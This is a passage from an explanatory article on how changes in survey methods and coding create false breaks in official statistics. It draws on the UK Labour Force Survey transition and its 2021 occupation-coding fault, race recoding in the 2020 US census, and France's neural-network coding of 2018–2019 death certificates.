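Here *y*ₜ is the published figure in month *t*, *L*ₜ is the underlying trend, *S*ₜ is the regular seasonal pattern and *e*ₜ is chance error. The step term *D*ₜ is 0 before the changeover and 1 from then on, so *β* is the size of the break. If a method is phased in, the step has to rise gradually too, for instance by a fifth each quarter when a fifth of the sample switches each quarter.

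Suppose unemployment has been falling by 0.05 points a month and stands at 6.50% in December. The model predicts 6.45% in January, 6.40% in February and so on. If the published figures are 0.3 points higher each month, the estimate of *β* is 0.3, and the office can add 0.3 points to the old figures.

Estimating the break with a step term works only if nothing else changed the series at the moment of the switch. Suppose a recession began in January and raised unemployment by 0.2 points, while the new method added only 0.1. The model would still find a break of 0.3, and the adjustment would remove the start of the recession from the data. Many statistical offices faced this problem in spring 2020, when they stopped interviewing people at home just as the pandemic closed workplaces. The CPS had a milder version of it. In January 1994 BLS also introduced new population weights based on the 1990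 census, and a step term would have combined the two changes. Polivka and Miller avoided this by applying the 1990 weights to all their data.

The uncertainty is also often large. If the trend can move by 0.1 or 0.2 points in a month, a break of 0.1 points can't be distinguished from an ordinary change in January. Waiting for more data helps only up to a point, because the real movement in that one month remains unknown. Polivka and Miller tried replacing their separate monthly averages with a smooth trend so they could drop one of their assumptions, but even with two overlapping surveys, the standard errors became too large to be useful.

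A related series that kept its own method can help, as the payroll data and insurance claims did in 1994. If a recession begins in the month of the switch, that series should react too, and the statistical model can take its movement into account. The analyst then has to assume that the relationship between the two series didn't change that month. With or without such a series, the analyst needs to know when the switch happened. If a supplier changes an AI model without telling anyone, the analyst has no date at which to put the step.

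### The UK's Transformed Labour Force Survey

The UK is now in the middle of a longer parallel run. Its Labour Force Survey questionnaire had become long, and response had fallen so far by 2023 that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) temporarily suspended the estimates based on it, according to *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog. The replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, asks people to answer online first. Its short core version started in July 2025 with 90,000 households a quarter in Great Britain and takes a household about 15 minutes. ONS planned to follow up half of these households, for up to five rounds in all.

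In July 2025 ONS was aiming to base its headline figures on the new survey from November 2026, or from 2027 if it needed more data to judge their quality. After a formal assessment in July 2026, it concluded that the survey was not ready. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, set out the next steps: a progress check in January 2027, another full assessment in July and, if all goes well, a switch in November 2027. ONS has held back even experimental results until the effects of recent design changes have worked through. There is no published estimate yet of how large a break users should expect.

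An earlier trial, the Labour Market Survey, provides the closest available measurement of the difference. ONS found no statistically significant difference from the old survey in the headline rates of employment, unemployment or inactivity, but it did find significantly more people aged 16 to 24 who were both working and in full-time education. This fits the American experience, in which questionnaires most easily missed small and casual jobs. A non-significant difference in a trial is also only weak evidence against a break of a few tenths of a point, which is large enough to matter for an unemployment rate.

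ONS has a second way of measuring the break. In July 2025 it began a crossover survey, which invited 3,500 households that had just finished their fifth and last round of the old survey to complete the new one online. Because the same people answer both, any difference in the results comes mostly from the questions and the mode, although some people will have changed jobs in between. Households that sat through five rounds are also unusually cooperative, so the crossover can't measure how much of the change in the figures will come from the online survey reaching different people. Unlike in the American test, households move only from the old survey to the new one, not in both directions. OSR's *Progress against 2025 recommendations* noted in April 2026 that ONS had collected more crossover data in autumn 2025 but had yet to report any findings. OSR also observed that ONS had listed its measures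 of success for the new survey without specifying what level would count as success, for example for sample size.

Polivka and Miller could solve their equations because they had some reason to think each method, and each survey's own effect, had stayed the same throughout. Both British surveys are changing. ONS planned to add help in people's homes from October 2025 and to stop repeating every question in later rounds from January 2026, and it made further improvements in April 2026. With five rounds, each change takes a year or more to reach the whole sample.

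The old survey is also changing. Since 2023, ONS has raised its response by recruiting interviewers, paying respondents more and returning to face-to-face visits. ONS warns that these improvements have probably affected the figures, and the effect seems to be large. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the survey put the number of employees in the three months to August at 314,000 more than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. The two sources define employees differently, but that alone would not normally explain a gap of about 400,000 in growth. If ONS measured the break against the old survey in 2025 and again in 2027, it could get different results even if the new survey had not changed.

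ONS is trying to find out how much of this comes from who responds. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) describe linking tax records of people's pay to the old survey. Researchers can then look for patterns of non-response related to employment and test how the estimates would change if the weights included payroll information. They call the work early-stage and do not yet propose using it in official figures.

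Running both surveys at once also harms them. In the United States, interviewers on the test survey had lighter caseloads. In the UK, the two surveys compete for staff and money, which McKeown and Lambert acknowledge affects the quality of both. In 2026 the old survey's telephone operation ran short of interviewers and completed fewer interviews than planned. ONS found a minimal effect on the headline estimates but small, noticeable effects on average hours and total hours worked.

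The switch will also change how jobs and industries are coded, because respondents now type their own descriptions with no interviewer to ask for more detail. For industry, ONS uses a tool that first matches the text with fixed rules and then applies machine learning. It has been testing a search box that suggests answers as people type, and exploring an AI alternative. In August 2026 industry and occupation data were still on its list of problems to solve before the switch. A false trend in an industry could therefore come from a change in the question, the survey mode or the coding method, and comparing the two surveys' totals would not show which. Coding the same typed answers with both the old and new methods would at least show how much of the trend came from the coding.

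## UK occupations from 2021: a coding fault announced 18 months later

Coding has already caused one false shift in the UK's Labour Force Survey. In January 2021 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved its household surveys from the 2010 edition of the Standard Occupational Classification to the 2020 edition. A fault in the coding step then put some people in the wrong occupation. ONS announced the fault 18 months later, on 18 July 2022. It urged caution about some detailed occupations but said users could still rely on its headline figures.

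SOC 2020 sorts jobs into 412 detailed occupations, each with a four-digit code. The first digit gives one of nine major groups, such as 2 for professional occupations and 3 for associate professional occupations. The fault mainly affected the figures for detailed occupations, while those for major groups stayed almost right throughout.

### The word "qualified"

To code a job, an interviewer matches the respondent's description to an entry in a long index. Each entry has a job title, terms that narrow down the industry, and sometimes a third field called "additional information". In its September 2022 analysis of the fault, the Office for National Statistics gives the example of two entries that both read "accountant, financial, coal mine". They differ only in that one has "qualified" as its additional information, but they lead to occupations in different parts of the classification.

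The fault lay in how the surveys handled this third field. ONS does not describe the mechanism any further, but if a tool ignored "qualified", for example, it would give both kinds of accountant the same code, and one occupation's count would include people who belong in the other. No learned model was involved. The index is a fixed list, and a clerk who used it carefully would have coded both accountants correctly.

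### How ONS looked for the damage

ONS already knew the cause when it measured the damage, and it started with the index. It grouped the entries that were identical except for their additional information. It then dropped every group in which all the entries led to the same four-digit code, because a mix-up there would not change the code. ONS classed the occupations in the remaining groups as potentially affected and all others as unaffected.

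This search shows which occupations the fault could affect, but not how many people were affected. To estimate that, ONS used people interviewed both in the last quarter of 2020, under SOC 2010, and in the first quarter of 2021, under SOC 2020. There were many of them because households stay in the Labour Force Survey for five quarters. ONS matched each new code to its equivalent in the old classification and compared the two codes for each person to estimate how many people were probably coded correctly and how many were at risk of miscoding.

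An accountant might be coded as a chartered accountant in November 2020 and as an unqualified finance worker in February 2021. The new code could be right if she had changed jobs, but if she was doing the same work, the coding is the more likely explanation for the change. This comparison resembles the double coding of US death certificates, except that the two codes come from two interviews, and she may have described her job differently in each.

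For its last comparison, ONS used the Annual Population Survey, which combines four quarters of the Labour Force Survey with extra households. It checked whether the occupations at risk were also the ones whose figures had moved unusually since 2021. This check provides weaker evidence than the other two steps because much of the Annual Population Survey consists of the same miscoded interviews, and the new classification and the pandemic were changing the figures at the same time.

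ONS then sorted the 412 occupations by the share of their cases in which the qualifying information could have caused a mistake.

| Potential impact | Share of cases at risk | Number of occupations | Share of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 50% | 209 | 50.7% |
| Moderate | 5% to 50% | 90 | 21.8% |
| Low | Less than 5% | 113 | 27.4% |

These bands measure exposure to the fault, not the number of coding errors. An occupation in which 60% of the job titles depend on a qualifier counts as high impact even if most of its members have the right code, and ONS thought that most did. ONS probably could not have been more exact with this method. If 20,000 workers had given interviews in both quarters, the average detailed occupation would have had about 49. Even if a tenth of those had the wrong code, an estimate for that occupation would rest on five people.

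### What remained at the level of major groups

ONS had enough people to estimate a net effect for the nine major groups. It kept only those who had jobs and valid codes in both quarters and had been in the same job for at least 12 months. It excluded everyone whose major group was the same in both quarters, and everyone whose group had changed only because SOC 2020 puts their job in a different one. The remaining people had stayed with their employer but changed major group, most likely because of the fault.

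Correcting the high-impact occupations would have changed the major groups very little. The largest rise was 0.3%, for professional occupations, and the largest fall was 0.2%, for associate professional occupations.

In any quarter, some people's codes change between interviews because they describe their job differently or the interviewer picks another entry. ONS mentions no baseline for these changes. This omission probably matters little here but could matter elsewhere. ONS could have got a baseline by running the same comparison on two quarters of 2020, before the classification changed, and subtracting the result. The filter also leaves out everyone who had recently started a job, and their codes may have been better or worse than the rest.

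ONS also checked whether the fault could distort comparisons between groups of people. Workers in the high-impact occupations had almost the same mix of ages, sexes, ethnic groups and regions as all workers, and the largest regional differences were about 0.2 percentage points. ONS concluded that there should be no overall bias, but the check is weak evidence for this. The high-impact occupations are half of the classification, so their workers were always likely to resemble the whole workforce. A bias would come from the people who were actually miscoded. For example, if qualified accountants are older than unqualified ones, mixing them up changes the age profile of both occupations, and a comparison of regional shares would not reveal it.

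### Why nobody saw it in the headline figures

The employment and unemployment rates do not use occupation codes, so coding errors could not change them. The checks on these rates, the most important figures, therefore could not have found the fault.

The major groups do use the codes, but most of the mistakes were between occupations in the same group. ONS gives the example of a sales assistant who gets the code for a different type of sales assistant. Suppose two such occupations have 10,000 members each, and the tool moves 2,000 people from the first to the second and 500 the other way. The first then appears to shrink by 15% in a single quarter, to 8,500, and the second appears to grow by 15%, to 11,500, while the major group's total stays the same. In the terms used for the gardeners, the gross error is 2,500 people and the net error for the group is zero.

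The fault did not affect the 2021 census, but a separate mistake there shows the same thing one level up. The Office for National Statistics had placed generalist and specialist doctors under science, research, engineering and technology professionals (code 21) instead of health professionals (code 22), and corrected this in July 2023. Until then, a count of health professionals would have left out these doctors, but the total for major group 2, which contains both codes, was unaffected.

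ONS does routinely check the variables one by one. DCMS's *Economic Estimates*, a technical report from the UK's culture department, describes how ONS compares the frequencies of every variable in each quarter's Labour Force Survey data with those of the quarter before, and investigates any large jump to decide whether it comes from the questionnaire, from processing or from the real world. In the first quarter of 2021, ONS could readily attribute any jump in a detailed occupation to the new classification. From the second quarter on, both sets of data contained the same fault, so the comparison would have looked normal. That is probably how the error got through. Any check against the previous period has this limit, because it can catch a break only in the period when the break first appears.

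Few outsiders could help. According to the UK Data Service's catalogue entry for one of the survey's data files, *Quarterly Labour Force Survey, July - September, 2023*, the standard version for researchers gives occupations to only three digits. Anyone who wants the four-digit codes has to become an accredited researcher and explain why they need them.

### The users who needed the detail

The Migration Advisory Committee advises the UK government on immigration. In August 2022 the Home Office asked it to review the Shortage Occupation List, which let employers sponsor migrants for certain jobs at 80% of the usual going rate (Civil Service World, *Home Office delays job market review over data hiccup*). The list covers individual occupations, so accurate data on major groups did not help. In the committee's *Letter to Home Office on SOL review and SOC 2020 issues* (2022), its chair, Brian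 Bell, wrote that the committee had no confidence in the data and could not reasonably base recommendations on it.

The committee could have gone back to SOC 2010, but ONS had stopped producing labour market data directly on that basis at the end of 2020, so some of the committee's indicators of shortage would have missed the whole recovery from the pandemic. Kevin Foster, the immigration minister, preferred to wait for ONS's September update. In his *Letter to the MAC on use of SOC 2010 data*, Foster (2022) wrote that SOC 2010 would be the fallback if the repair took too long, and that industries would then have to supply particularly strong evidence of their own to make up for the old data.

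The Migration Advisory Committee fell back on SOC 2010, according to its *Construction and hospitality shortage review* (2023). The miscoding was only one cause of the delay, because the Home Office paused the review again, for other reasons, from the end of September 2022 until February 2023. But if ONS had coded the answers to both classifications for the first year or two, the committee would have had recent SOC 2010 figures, and comparing the two sets of codes might well have exposed the fault.

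In June 2022, less than four weeks before the announcement, the culture department (DCMS) published its first estimates of jobs and pay in "creative occupations" under SOC 2020 and asked for comments on the new list of those occupations. On 4 November it removed these estimates, the four-digit figures behind them, and its breakdowns by socio-economic class, which ONS derives partly from occupation. The same day, it withdrew a table on socio-economic background and current occupation that had been public for almost nine months as part of an earlier release. DCMS kept its figures for whole industries online because they use a separate set of codes. Its technical report, last updated in December 2024, still described the creative occupation estimates for 2021 and 2022 as forthcoming, although ONS had by then fixed the problem.

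ONS's pay survey, the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings, uses Labour Force Survey occupation data in its weights, but only at the level of major groups, so ONS expected any effect to be minimal.

### The correction

On 26 September 2022 the Office for National Statistics published the impact level of each of the 412 codes, which showed users which occupations were fairly safe to use. Repairing the data took much longer. ONS planned to recode the answers partly by program and partly by clerks. The work covered people's main jobs, second jobs, last jobs, jobs held a year earlier, apprenticeships, redundancies and the questions on social mobility. ONS would then recalculate everything derived from those codes, including socio-economic class.

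The Office for National Statistics (ONS) aimed to publish its revision in spring 2023 but postponed it twice for further analysis and quality checks. It released *Revision of miscoded occupational data in the ONS Labour Force Survey, UK* (2023) on 11 July 2023, two and a half years after the fault began. The revision covers January 2021 to September 2022.

Revising the old data mattered as much as repairing the tool. In the example of the two sales occupations, repairing the tool without revising the old data would have moved the first from 8,500 members back to 10,000, a false rise of almost 18%. Repairing the US programs that miscoded newborn sepsis would have created a second break in the same way. An office can revise old data only if it has kept people's descriptions of their jobs. If it has stored only the codes, it can see that something went wrong but can't recode the jobs.

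ONS advised anyone who had already analysed the faulty codes to revisit their results. The UK Data Service's 2024 catalogue still carried a warning about occupation data for 2021 and 2022. A study that used an early copy of the files may still report changes in detailed occupations that never happened.

### Which of these checks would catch a model's error

ONS's search of the index depends on having a list of entries that people can read. A neural network has no such list, but the index can still be used to test it. Every entry comes with its correct code, so an office can run all of them through a new coder before launch and check the results. For a learned model, the most useful cases are pairs of entries that differ by a single qualifying word. Adding "qualified", for example, should change the model's code wherever it changes the code in the index. A test like this on the working survey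 system would very likely have found the ONS fault before January 2021. The test is weaker for a model trained on the index, which might code every entry correctly and still miscode an accountant who says she "does the books for a mine".

Comparing the codes given to people interviewed twice needs only the codes, so it works for any coder. An office could do it every quarter. If 8% of people who stay in the same job normally change code between interviews, but 14% do in the quarter when a new model is introduced, the model needs checking. As with the death certificates, someone would then have to read the answers to see which code is right.

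The check also has two weaknesses that matter more for models than they did for ONS. It misses any mistake that a model makes in both quarters. And drift tends to begin with new job titles, which are most common among people who have just started a job, and the comparison leaves those people out. The check fails completely if the office copies last quarter's code forward for anyone whose job has not changed, much as the American laptops carried forward the length of people's unemployment.

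Comparison with a longer series would catch only large jumps in a model's output for otherwise steady occupations. Checking major groups would work no better for a model than it did for the index, because a model also tends to confuse similar jobs, which are mostly in the same major group.

ONS will soon have another chance to run these tests in advance. It has consulted users on the next revision of the classification and updated the results in August 2026, according to its *Standard Occupational Classification 2020 (SOC2020) revision consultation*. The revision will create new detailed occupations where job titles have multiplied and merge others. The detailed figures will therefore jump again for legitimate reasons, which could again make a coding fault hard to spot.

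## The 2020 US census: a recoding rule and the rise in multiracial Americans

Each accountant miscoded in the UK surveys had a correct code, which ONS eventually assigned. The Census Bureau moved far more people between categories in the 2020 US census, but it did so deliberately and considers the new figures better.

The number of people counted as "two or more races" rose from 9.0 million (2.9% of the population) in the 2010 census to 33.8 million (10.2%) in the 2020 census. News reports called this a multiracial boom, but the Census Bureau's annual sample survey, the American Community Survey (ACS), had found only 3.4% in 2019, when it still used the 2010 method. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), by a National Academies panel of outside experts, compares the two sources.

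| Share of population | 2010 census | 2019 ACS | 2020 ACS | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | 72.4% | 72.0% | 62.7% | 61.6% |
| "Some other race" alone | 6.2% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Two or more races | 2.9% | 3.4% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 16.3% | 18.4% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The ACS adopted the new method in 2020, and its multiracial share rose by eight points in a year, an increase of almost 27 million people in a country with fewer than 4 million births a year. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 survey, and the Census Bureau's *Improvements to the Race Question* (2021) advises against comparing the survey's experimental estimates with the standard ones. But a disruption large enough to explain the jump would probably also have changed the Hispanic share, which barely moved.

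### One form through the program

The census asks first whether a person is of Hispanic origin and then asks for race. People may tick several race boxes, including White, Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, various Asian and Pacific Islander groups, and "some other race". Federal standards from 1997 do not treat Hispanic as a race, so a Hispanic person can be White, Black or any other race. Many Hispanics find that no box fits, and in 2010 about 37% of Hispanics were counted as "some other race" alone.

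In 2020 the Bureau changed the form and the coding at the same time. It added lines under the White and Black boxes where people could print their origins. It also captured up to 200 characters of each written answer instead of 30, and assigned up to six codes to each line instead of two. Written answers to the race question rose from almost 38 million to almost 336 million.

Suppose a woman born in Buenos Aires ticks "yes" for Hispanic origin and White for race, and writes "Argentina" on the new line under White. The program never removes a ticked box, so it keeps White. It also finds Argentina among the Hispanic origins in the Bureau's code list and, since Hispanic is not a race under the standards, assigns that origin to "some other race". The published tables therefore count her as multiracial. The 2010 form had no such line, so she would have been counted as white alone. In 2020, a sister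 who ticked the same boxes but left the line blank would also be counted as white alone.

The same rules classified a person who ticked White and wrote "Cherokee" as white and American Indian, and one who ticked White and wrote "South African" as white and black. They classified someone who ticked Black and wrote "Guyanese" as black and "some other race". The program could also override answers to the Hispanic question, so it counted people who ticked "not Hispanic" but wrote "Mexican" under race as Hispanic.

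The program followed fixed rules, and no learned model was involved. The Bureau's specialists coded written answers using a published list, and the rules for turning codes into races were the same for everyone.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a true answer, and people disagree about what that is here. If multiracial people are those who ticked two or more boxes, the new rules have a specificity problem. With the true share still at 3.4%, the program would have had to reclassify about 7% of single-race people as multiracial to reach 10.2%. If being multiracial instead depends on the mix of origins people report, the old method had poor sensitivity, and the new one found the people the old one had missed.

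### The age pattern

*The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024) argues that the boom was largely a statistical illusion. Starr and Pao reason that a real rise should be largest among the young, because births to couples of different races add multiracial people at the youngest ages and new ways of describing oneself should also spread faster among the young. Between 2000 and 2010 the multiracial count grew most at younger ages. Between 2010 and 2020 it rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or over and by more than 450% among those aged 45 to 64, but by smaller percentages among younger people.

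Everyone who was 65 or over in 2020 had been at least 55 in 2010. Immigration and deaths could hardly have multiplied a category eightfold among them in ten years, so nearly all of the rise must come from people already in the country whom the census counted as one race in 2010 and two in 2020. Either they answered differently or the Bureau coded them differently. Starr and Pao find it implausible that older people took up a multiracial identity many times faster than the young, so the change of method is the likelier cause.

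The percentage increases make the contrast between older people and children look starker than it is. If 1% of older people and 6% of children were multiracial in 2010, and the new method added six percentage points to both groups, the multiracial share would rise by 600% among older people and 100% among children. So the figures don't show that recoding was more common among older people. The argument still works, because real causes should have added very little to the multiracial share among older people.

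Any statistical office can run this check on its own tables before publishing them. The office needs only a reasonable idea of which groups a real cause would affect, not the raw answers. For example, a sudden rise in gardeners would look suspicious if it were just as large among people who had been in the same job for thirty years as among new recruits. The check can't measure the size of a break, and it doesn't work when the real and false causes would affect the same groups.

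Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The "Rise" of Multiracials?*, used a stricter version of the check. They grouped people in the ACS by decade of birth, since people born in the 1950s should be about as multiracial in 2020 as they were in 2010. Among Black and Asian Americans, the multiracial share rose roughly steadily from one birth decade to the next, as expected. Among Hispanics, it jumped by almost 40 percentage points in every birth decade at once.

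### White Hispanics

The number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million in 2010 to 20.3 million in 2020, accounting for about 17 million of the 25 million people added to the multiracial count. Starr and Pao compared the 2019 and 2021 ACS, a gap that leaves little time for real change. Between the two surveys, the number of Hispanics counted as white alone fell by about two thirds, and the number counted as white and "some other race" rose about eightfold.

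The recoding also affected the census's most widely reported result. The Bureau announced that the white-alone population had shrunk by 8.6% since 2010, and the *Washington Post* called it the first such fall since 1790. The drop was about 19 million people. Applying the published shares to the population totals shows that about 14 million of that drop was among Hispanics, the group whose coding had changed most.

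Starr and Pao found the same shift among people with ancestry in Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe, three countries with white minorities descended from European settlers. The numbers are small, but the number of people counted as white alone fell sharply, while the number counted as both black and white rose sharply.

### What the public data cannot show

None of this evidence identifies any individual whom the program recoded. The public ACS files give each person's final race, but not the boxes they ticked or the origins they wrote. As an imperfect substitute, Starr and Pao used a separate survey question on ancestry, for which the Bureau codes up to two answers. In 2021, the largest group of people counted as Native were those counted as both Native and white who had listed no Native ancestry. They may have written a tribe under the White box because of a distant relative, or they may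 have ticked both boxes, and the data fit either explanation.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new form from the effect of the new coding. A line that asks for origins may lead people to think about their grandparents and tick an extra box, and changing the coding program would not undo that.

Ventura and Flores tried to make the 2020 and 2021 data comparable with 2010. They stopped counting most Hispanics with "some other race" plus one other race as multiracial, unless their ancestry answers suggested a mixture. They concluded that the new processing had doubled the multiracial share of the whole population and multiplied it by seven among Hispanics. But their adjustment covers only Hispanics. It still counts the white people whom the program recoded as part Cherokee or part black as multiracial, so doubling may be an underestimate.

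They also compared the ACS with the Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, which hardly changed its race coding in this period. After allowing for age, income, region and other factors, the odds that a Hispanic person was multiracial were almost 16 times higher in 2021 than in 2010 in the unadjusted ACS, and no higher in the Current Population Survey. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the Current Population Survey has no "some other race" box, so it could not have recorded a real rise in Hispanics who saw themselves as white and something else.

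### The Bureau's case

The Census Bureau set out the new rules in *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) before it released the results, and warned that the figures would reflect the new rules as well as real change. It also explained what the old rules left out. The 30-character limit cut off "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American" in the middle of "Portuguese". When someone wrote "Cuban", "Thai" and "Filipino" on one line of the race question, the 2010 rules dropped "Cuban" because they ranked race groups above Hispanic ones. In 2020 coders recorded up to six answers, from left to right. The Bureau had tested the changes in 2015 and 2018, and it says they give a more accurate picture of how people identify.

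The Bureau also could not use the question format its research supported, a single question that listed Hispanic alongside the races. That format would have left very few people in the "some other race" category, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the standards, did not approve it in time for 2020.

Starr and Pao reply that the program treats ancestry as identity and national origin as race, though most South Africans in the United States, for example, are white. The Bureau said in 1994 that its race data reflect self-identification, and Starr and Pao want it to stop correcting people who tick one box. The recoding also matters for civil rights enforcement. Since 2000 the government has counted people who are white and one minority race as members of the minority for that purpose, so someone who ticked only White can now be counted as black.

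The Bureau's case is strong for people who wrote several groups, since the 2020 rules keep more of what they wrote. It is much weaker for the woman from Buenos Aires, because she named a country and the program turned it into a second race that she had not claimed.

### The real part of the rise

Some of the growth is real. Ventura and Flores found that non-Hispanic black people born in the 2010s had about 5.5 times the odds of being multiracial of those born in the 1940s. The Current Population Survey, whose coding had barely changed, gives almost the same ratio, 5.4. But growth that comes with each new generation is far too slow to triple a national share in a year.

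The New York City Department of City Planning (2023), in *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population*, judged that most of the city's rise was real. Excluding Hispanic residents, the number of multiracial New Yorkers doubled from 148,676 to 299,959. The number who were both black and white doubled to 46,800, and the number who were white and Asian nearly doubled to 76,900. The department treated those two increases as real, but it attributed a rise of 45,000 in people counted as black and "some other race" to the new form. Many of these people may be Guyanese, and the rise could explain half of the apparent fall of 84,400 in the city's black population.

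The department's own figures only narrowly support "most". With the similar rise among people counted as white and "some other race" included, the suspect part comes to roughly 72,000, a little under half of the total increase. The department also didn't test whether recoding had affected the groups it treated as real. For example, the program could have counted someone who ticked White and wrote "Jamaican" as both black and white.

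The department's other step is more reliable. It counted everyone in each race they belonged to, alone or in combination. By this count, the city's black population fell by only 9,300, and its white population rose by 100,400 instead of falling by 3,000. The program never removes a ticked box, so adding a second race can't take anyone out of these counts. The program can still inflate the counts for races it adds, such as American Indian.

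The Census Bureau's population estimates have no "some other race" category, so people in that category have to be spread across the named races. With the 2020 census treated this way, the National Academies panel's rough national figure for the multiracial share is 4.0%. The Bureau's own estimate for 2020, carried forward from the 2010 census, was 2.9%. The difference of about 3.6 million people could be real growth, recoding into named races, or both.

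### A recount nobody has published

The panel concluded in 2023 that the contribution of the new method was "not knowable". The Bureau had published a list matching the old codes to the new ones, but no counts of the 2020 population under the 2010 rules. The panel recommended that the Bureau recode a sample of the 2020 answers the old way and publish a bridge between the two censuses. This double coding would give a comparability ratio like those for US deaths.

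Recoding the 2020 answers under the 2010 rules should not be hard, since the Bureau keeps the detailed codes for research. The Bureau would ignore whatever people wrote under the White and Black boxes, cut the other answers to 30 characters and apply the old ranking. This would isolate the effect of the coding. To measure the effect of the form as well, the Bureau would have to run the old and new versions in parallel.

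The Census Bureau had not done such a recount by January 2025, according to ABC News' *Multiracial boom in 2020 census was mostly an illusion, researchers say*. The historian Margo Anderson, who sat on the National Academies panel, said researchers had been asking for one since 2021. William Frey, a demographer at the Brookings Institution, thought the change mattered little to most users. The Bureau does not appear to have published a recount or a public file with people's full answers since.

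Approved researchers can link individual answers across surveys inside the government's secure data centres. *Ethnoracial Transformations?* (Anders, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) linked the 2010 census answers of 22.9 million people to their answers in the ACS between 2010 and 2019. Even people who filled in both forms in 2010 sometimes gave different races, so some movement between categories is normal, as with the UK occupation codes. Ventura and Flores report from this work that 80% of Hispanics identified as multiracial in the later data had been white alone in 2010. That fits the recoding explanation, but it doesn't show how many had ticked a second box themselves.

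The Bureau can't publish every written answer, because an unusual one could identify a person. It could publish a sample file with an extra column for the boxes people ticked, separate from the race the program assigned. Anyone could then continue the old series, at least approximately, and judge the new rules for themselves. ONS could repair its occupation data because it had kept the raw answers. Publishing some form of the raw answers also lets other people find mistakes.

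An error in the 2020 American Community Survey (ACS) showed how much recoding can hide. The Census Bureau normally recodes Brazilians who say they are Hispanic as not Hispanic, because the standards' definition of the term excludes them. In 2020 that step failed, so the published data showed what Brazilians had actually answered, and 70% were counted as Hispanic, compared with 3% to 4% in 2019 and 2021.

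### Plans for 2030

In 2024 OMB approved the combined question, with new categories for Hispanic and for Middle Eastern or North African, which would cause another break in the data. In a 2015 test, about 70% of Hispanics chose Hispanic alone and only 5.5% identified with two of the traditional races, whereas the 2020 census counted nearly a third of Hispanics as multiracial. If the Bureau kept the old definition of multiracial, the increase could largely disappear in the next census even if no one's identity had changed.

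OMB has since moved the deadline for adopting the new standards to March 2027. In May 2026 the Bureau said it would keep the 1997 standards for the 2027 ACS, as the news site TPM reports in *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026).

A larger change may overtake this one. In September, the Census Bureau proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would restrict demographic questions on the census form. According to Contreras (2026), *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, the Bureau would stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census but could still ask in the ACS and take some data from government records. The Bureau says a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. The public submitted more than 100,000 comments before the comment period closed on 2 November.

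The proposal does not say whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, a person's recorded race in 2030 could depend on what a clerk or form recorded years earlier, under the categories the agency used then. To make the two censuses comparable, the Bureau would then need to match the records to the same people's 2020 data, including both the boxes they ticked and the races the program gave them.

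## French deaths in 2018 and 2019: a neural network codes a third of the certificates

In the cases covered so far, people or fixed rules did the coding. For deaths in 2018 and 2019, France used a neural network to code about a third of the certificates, then estimated how much this had changed the total for each cause of death.

CépiDc, the centre at the medical research institute Inserm that compiles the French figures, used the network to clear a backlog. EU rules give it 24 months from the end of a year to deliver that year's figures, so those for 2018 were due by the end of 2020. CépiDc coded the 2020 deaths first because of the pandemic, and the final figures for 2018 and 2019 appeared only in September 2023.

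French coders normally start with Iris, the rule-based program that Ireland and Britain also adopted. *Les statistiques sur les causes de décès* (Coudin and Robert, 2024) describes how Iris looks up the doctor's words in a dictionary of 157,000 expressions and then applies the ICD's rules to choose the underlying cause. Iris rejects any certificate it can't finish, usually because the dictionary step failed. Doctors misspell words, add remarks unrelated to the cause, and use ambiguous abbreviations. "TA", for example, can mean blood pressure or a suicide attempt. Iris finishes about 80% of certificates in Italy and England but only about 63% in France.

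People usually code the certificates that Iris's rules can't. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining a deep-learning-based approach* that Iris could not code 38% of the 2018 and 2019 certificates, and that CépiDc didn't have the staff to code them by hand. In the final figures, the rules coded 62% of certificates, the neural network 34% and people 3%.

### From the doctor's words to a code

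CépiDc treated coding as translation from French medical phrases into ICD codes. Its network is a transformer, a design that researchers first built to translate between languages and that today's large language models also use. Falissard, Morgand and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model for Prediction of Underlying Cause*, had already shown that a neural network could learn the task from past certificates. For the final 2018 and 2019 figures, CépiDc trained its network on about 5.3 million certificates from 2011 to 2021 that the rules or people had coded.

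Suppose a woman of 55 dies, and her doctor writes cardiorespiratory arrest, fluid around the lungs, lung metastases and breast cancer on successive lines. A program joins the lines into one string and adds her sex, her age group, the year of death, the type of form, and whether the death looked natural. The network returns a code for each line, followed by one for the underlying cause, in this case breast cancer.

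CépiDc could use that last code, or it could feed the network's list of codes into Iris, which would apply the rules to select one. CépiDc also had an older version of the network, used for provisional figures in December 2022. Each certificate could therefore have up to four candidate codes, and a second network picked one, relying heavily on how many of the candidates matched. On certificates that people had coded, the second network's choice matched theirs 81.9% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the best single candidate.

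Unlike Iris, the network returns a code for every certificate, however unclear the text. CépiDc therefore needed another way to find the doubtful ones.

### Which certificates go to people

For each certificate, CépiDc estimated the probability that a human coder would have chosen the same code as the network. This confidence score depends mostly on which category the network assigned. It also depends on the length of the text, the probability the network gave to its code, and the gap between that probability and the one for its second choice. In a test on deaths from 2016 and 2017, the network's code matched the human coder's on 82% of certificates. If people had coded the quarter with the lowest scores, agreement would have risen to 91%. They would have had to code about half the certificates to get the same result if the certificates had been picked at random.

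CépiDc then set a target for each broad cause of death: at least 90% of the deaths placed there should belong there. Statisticians call this share precision. The rules and people had already coded part of each category, and CépiDc assumed that they had coded it correctly, so the network could be less precise than the target:

> precision needed from the network = (target − share already coded) / (1 − share already coded)

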